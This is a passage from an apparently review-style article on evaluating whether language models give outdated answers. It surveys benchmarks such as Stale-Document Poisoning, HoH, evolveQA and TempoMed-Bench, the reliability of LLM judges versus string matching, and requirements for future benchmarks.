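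The judge agreed with the human labels least often on platform policy, at 84%. The scores for each field imply that five of its six errors involving the superseded label occurred there. A second judge from another model family relabelled 840 medical responses and almost always agreed with the first (a kappa of 0.93). But the first judge already matched the human labels on 96% of medical responses, so this agreement is little evidence of its accuracy on platform policy.

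DAFE's judges, which saw only the accepted answers, passed 32% of wrong FreshQA responses. Showing the judge the old answer may explain part of the difference, since the judge can then match a stale response to something in its prompt instead of having to notice a mismatch. But the two studies also used different judges, questions and instructions. Nobody appears to have had the same judge grade the same responses with and without the old answer in the prompt.

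### What outdated documents do to answering models

The paper mainly studies what happens when a model knows the right answer and then reads an outdated document. The researchers asked each question without a document, kept the questions the model answered correctly, and asked them again with one outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is the share of the second answers that are no longer timely.

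With a neutral heading on the document, the rate was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew raised the rates to 66% and 75%. More capable models were also affected, and GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When the researchers supplied a current document, each of six models gave the timely answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. The models could evidently use documents, but they also followed outdated ones.

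The third label helps rule out the possibility that the documents merely confused the models. For Llama, going from the mildest prompt to the strongest multiplied the odds of a poisoned answer by 4.63, or by 4.76 when unclear responses were excluded. For Qwen, the figure was 4.98 both times. Most of the effect therefore came from models adopting the old advice.

Another experiment used 50 of the reversals and needed no judge. Each model received the same old document with an evaluation date before or after the change, and chose between the old and new answers. Given only the dates, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly on 6 of the 50 and Llama 3.1 70B on 7. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen switched on all 50, and Llama on 47 or 50 depending on the format. The poor results with dates alone are understandable, because a document's publication date doesn't show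 when its advice stopped applying.

Dates help much more when the model can see both versions. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. In one setup that retrieved old and new statements together, Qwen 2.5 14B answered 32.7% of 468 questions correctly without dates and 98.3% when each statement showed its year. A judge would probably also benefit more from seeing both values with their dates, or one value with an end date, than from seeing a single publication date. The judges in the RFC study likewise saw both documents.

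### Where the old answers come from

The items in *Stale-Document Poisoning* are based on dated official sources, which take work to find and preserve. The researchers couldn't automatically archive the source page for 48 of the 87 medical items. Other benchmarks collect old answers with less human work.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compare monthly copies of Wikipedia:

1. A program finds sentences that changed between two copies.
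2. A small language model discards edits that don't change a fact. It was right on 96.8% of test cases.
3. A larger model writes a question with a current answer and an outdated one, and language models review the result.
4. If the fact changes again, the benchmark adds the new answer and keeps the earlier ones, marked as outdated.

This produced 96,124 questions, compared with FreshQA's 600. The method resembles the test from two FreshQA snapshots and has the same weakness, because an edit may correct a mistake rather than record a change in the fact. Editors may also update a page long after the fact changed, so the edit date shows only roughly when the old answer expired.

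HoH stores outdated answers but doesn't label them separately in its scores. Its judge rates each response "perfect" (1 point), "missing" (0) or "harmful" (−1). Responses that express uncertainty count as missing, while outdated and invented answers both count as harmful. Someone could use the stored answers to regrade the harmful responses and count the outdated ones without collecting new facts.

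evolveQA relies on announcements that already have dates: updates from Amazon's cloud service AWS and from Azure, and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. A language model groups announcements about the same detail, writes a question, and extracts an answer from each document. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then sees the current answer and the earlier ones, and labels the response current, outdated or incorrect. Between 23% and 55% of each model's answers on each source were outdated.

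Nakshatri and colleagues distinguish new values that replace old ones from new values that add to them. For example, the number of AWS regions that offer the search service Kendra went from 4 to 5 to 7, so "4" is now outdated. Kendra also gained new ways of checking which documents a user may see, but the old ways still work. A judge that labels a response "outdated" because it matches an earlier document could therefore mislabel a correct answer.

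A human check found evolveQA's judge 95.9% accurate, but the check is less informative than that figure suggests. Only 20 of the 100 sampled responses were ones the judge had labelled outdated. Even if the judge was right about all 20, its true error rate for that label could be as high as 14%. Some of the 100 responses also seem to be missing, because the published percentages correspond to only 74: 71 correct verdicts, two that confused "outdated" with "incorrect", and one other error. The reference answers were a larger source of error, since about one in twelve was wrong.

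The choice of judge also affected the results. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini regrade the answers of four Claude models, apparently only on questions where a new value had replaced the old one. On nearly the same questions, its acceptance rate was 1 to 16 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's for every model and source. Outdated answers were common under both judges, but a developer couldn't safely compare one judge's scores with the other's.

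Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, avoid the need for a judge by using multiple choice. Their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, compares successive guidelines from the same medical society on the same topic. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, for example, revised its advice as new drugs became available. Language models found 721 differences between guidelines and turned each into a question with five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible distractors, and "I don't know". These are the results for five of the models, in percent:

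| Model | Up to date | Outdated | Distractor | Don't know | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69 | 15.05 | 2.87 | 2.50 | 8.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11 | 16.85 | 3.06 | 0.00 | 8.98 |
| GPT-4o | 44.95 | 7.59 | 1.67 | 36.67 | 9.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.92 | 25.29 | 14.01 | 5.59 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.64 | 23.81 | 16.09 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 chose the outdated option about five times as often as the two distractors combined. If it had been guessing at random, it would have chosen the distractors twice as often as the outdated option, so old medical advice was clearly its main problem. Qwen 2.5 7B also chose the outdated option more often than the distractors, but by a much smaller margin, and many of its errors may have been guesses.

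The extra categories also change how GPT-4o compares with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's accuracy is ten points lower, but it chose a wrong recommendation only 9% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama, because it often said it didn't know. GPT-4o could well be the better model for medical advice.

A drawback of multiple choice is that the correct answer is among the options. In evolveQA, models scored 53% to 76% on multiple-choice questions but only 12% to 51% when they had to write the answer. But a fixed list of options avoids having to interpret a written answer that is vague or mentions two values.

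### Answers that are hard to label

Some of the best examples of hard cases come from 2026 studies of agent memory, in which a system stores facts over time and must answer from the latest ones. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of numbered statements in which a later statement replaces an earlier one about the same fact. Many of the later statements are deliberately false, such as one naming Harare as the capital of France, so that a model can't answer from training.

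The benchmark counts a response as correct if it contains the latest value. When the researchers read responses by hand, they found three kinds of mismatch between this rule and the meaning:

| Response | Latest value | Old value | String match | More suitable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harare", a remark that something had replaced it, then "Paris" | Harare | Paris | correct | unclear |
| "rugby union" | rugby | rugby union | correct | stale |
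| "goalie" | goaltender | center | incorrect | current |

A response can mention an outdated answer and still be right. "Friedrich Merz, who succeeded Olaf Scholz" correctly answers the chancellor question, while "Olaf Scholz or Friedrich Merz" doesn't choose between them. A program that searches for "Merz" passes both responses, and one that rejects any mention of "Scholz" fails both. An LLM judge can work out which man the response presents as chancellor, but its instructions need to specify how to grade a response that doesn't choose.

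This affected only two responses in the main experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues, because the prompt asked for the shortest possible answer. It can matter more in longer text. Murshed calls text that names both a current and an old value "hedged", and found it often in LangMem, a memory tool for agents. With one model, LangMem merged successive facts into short histories. Of the top results, 80.0% were current when judged by the source attached to each record, but only 14.7% were current when judged by their text, and 72.0% were hedged. A model that answered from these memories was right 61.3% of the time.

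The outdated answer "rugby union" passes as the current answer "rugby" because the old value contains the new one. Conversely, in three of StaleBench's 468 test facts, the current value contains an old one, so a perfect set of answers would score only 0.994. A program could avoid both errors by checking for the longest stored value first and ignoring shorter ones inside it.

A judge wouldn't necessarily do better here. Many grading guidelines accept an answer that is more specific than the reference, so a judge given only "rugby" as the reference might reasonably pass "rugby union". It would have a reason to reject that answer if the prompt also listed "rugby union" as the old value. But a judge should easily recognise "goalie" as another word for "goaltender", while a program would need a list of synonyms.

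*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for managing outdated memories, includes three questions for each of 100 cases. One asks about the current state, one assumes an old fact is still true, and one asks about the past. For a user who has moved from Sydney to San Francisco, "Sydney" is the right answer only to the question about the past.

String matching can handle the historical question if the benchmark stores "Sydney" as its reference answer. A judge given only "San Francisco" would have the same problem as a string-matching program. Separating historical questions from current ones matters for evaluating memory systems, because one that overwrote old memories answered every current question correctly but only 42% of the historical ones. Historical questions are hard for models even without a memory system. In a test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the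 right recommendation for 79.7% of questions about current guidelines and 37.7% of questions about older ones.

A judge has the clearest advantage over a program that searches for keywords when the question contains an outdated assumption. If the user asks for a restaurant near home in Sydney, a good response may say that the user no longer lives there. That correction has to mention Sydney, so a program that searches for the word could mistake it for the error. In PACMI, the judge instead receives a description of the expected behaviour for each question.

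These studies don't measure how much better a judge is than string matching. Poikarayil and colleagues compared string matching with their own reading, and Murshed used string matching throughout. PACMI used a judge, but the same DeepSeek model wrote and graded the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need to compare its grades with human ones. Some of PACMI's scores are also hard to reconcile. Without the step that checks a question's assumptions, the system gave wrong answers to 50 of the 100 questions with outdated assumptions, yet the paper reports that it corrected the assumption 80% of the time.

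### Requirements for a benchmark of stale answers

A benchmark should store every old value it can find and the dates when each was correct. One old value per question is often too few. If a question about Germany's chancellor lists Merz as the current answer and Scholz as the outdated one, the judge has nothing in its prompt to support labelling "Merkel" outdated. Storing dates also simplifies the judge's task. The judge could identify which stored value a response gives as its answer, or report that it gives none or more than one, and a program could then check whether that value was correct on the as-of date. The same stored match would work for historical questions and for answers that become correct again. The benchmark would also need to record whether each new value replaced the old one or was added to it.

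Tests of stale answers also need matched controls. *Stale-Document Poisoning* gave models the old and new recommendations for 87 medical questions, one at a time, and asked whether each was current. Llama called all 87 old recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 new ones. For a judge, the controls could be a current answer in similar words, a plausible answer that was never correct, and the same old answer to a question about an earlier date, as in the RFC study.

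The stale label should also be separate from refusals and other wrong answers. HoH labels refusals separately but groups stale answers with invented ones. *Stale-Document Poisoning* labels stale answers separately but puts the rest under one label. Four labels would cover the main cases: current, stale, wrong in another way, and no clear answer. People may find four labels even harder to apply consistently than three, so the instructions need examples of the hard cases.

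Finally, the human check needs at least 59 stale answers to show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 5% of them, even if the judge catches every one in the sample. A random sample of 200 responses might contain far fewer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* had 72, partly because its sample included responses to outdated documents.

Sampling from responses that the judge labelled outdated, as in evolveQA, shows how often that label is right, but it misses stale answers that the judge passed as current. Researchers could instead select responses that mention a stored old value, whatever the judge's label, and add a random sample to catch paraphrases. They should report the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, since overall agreement would depend on how many stale answers they had added to the test set.
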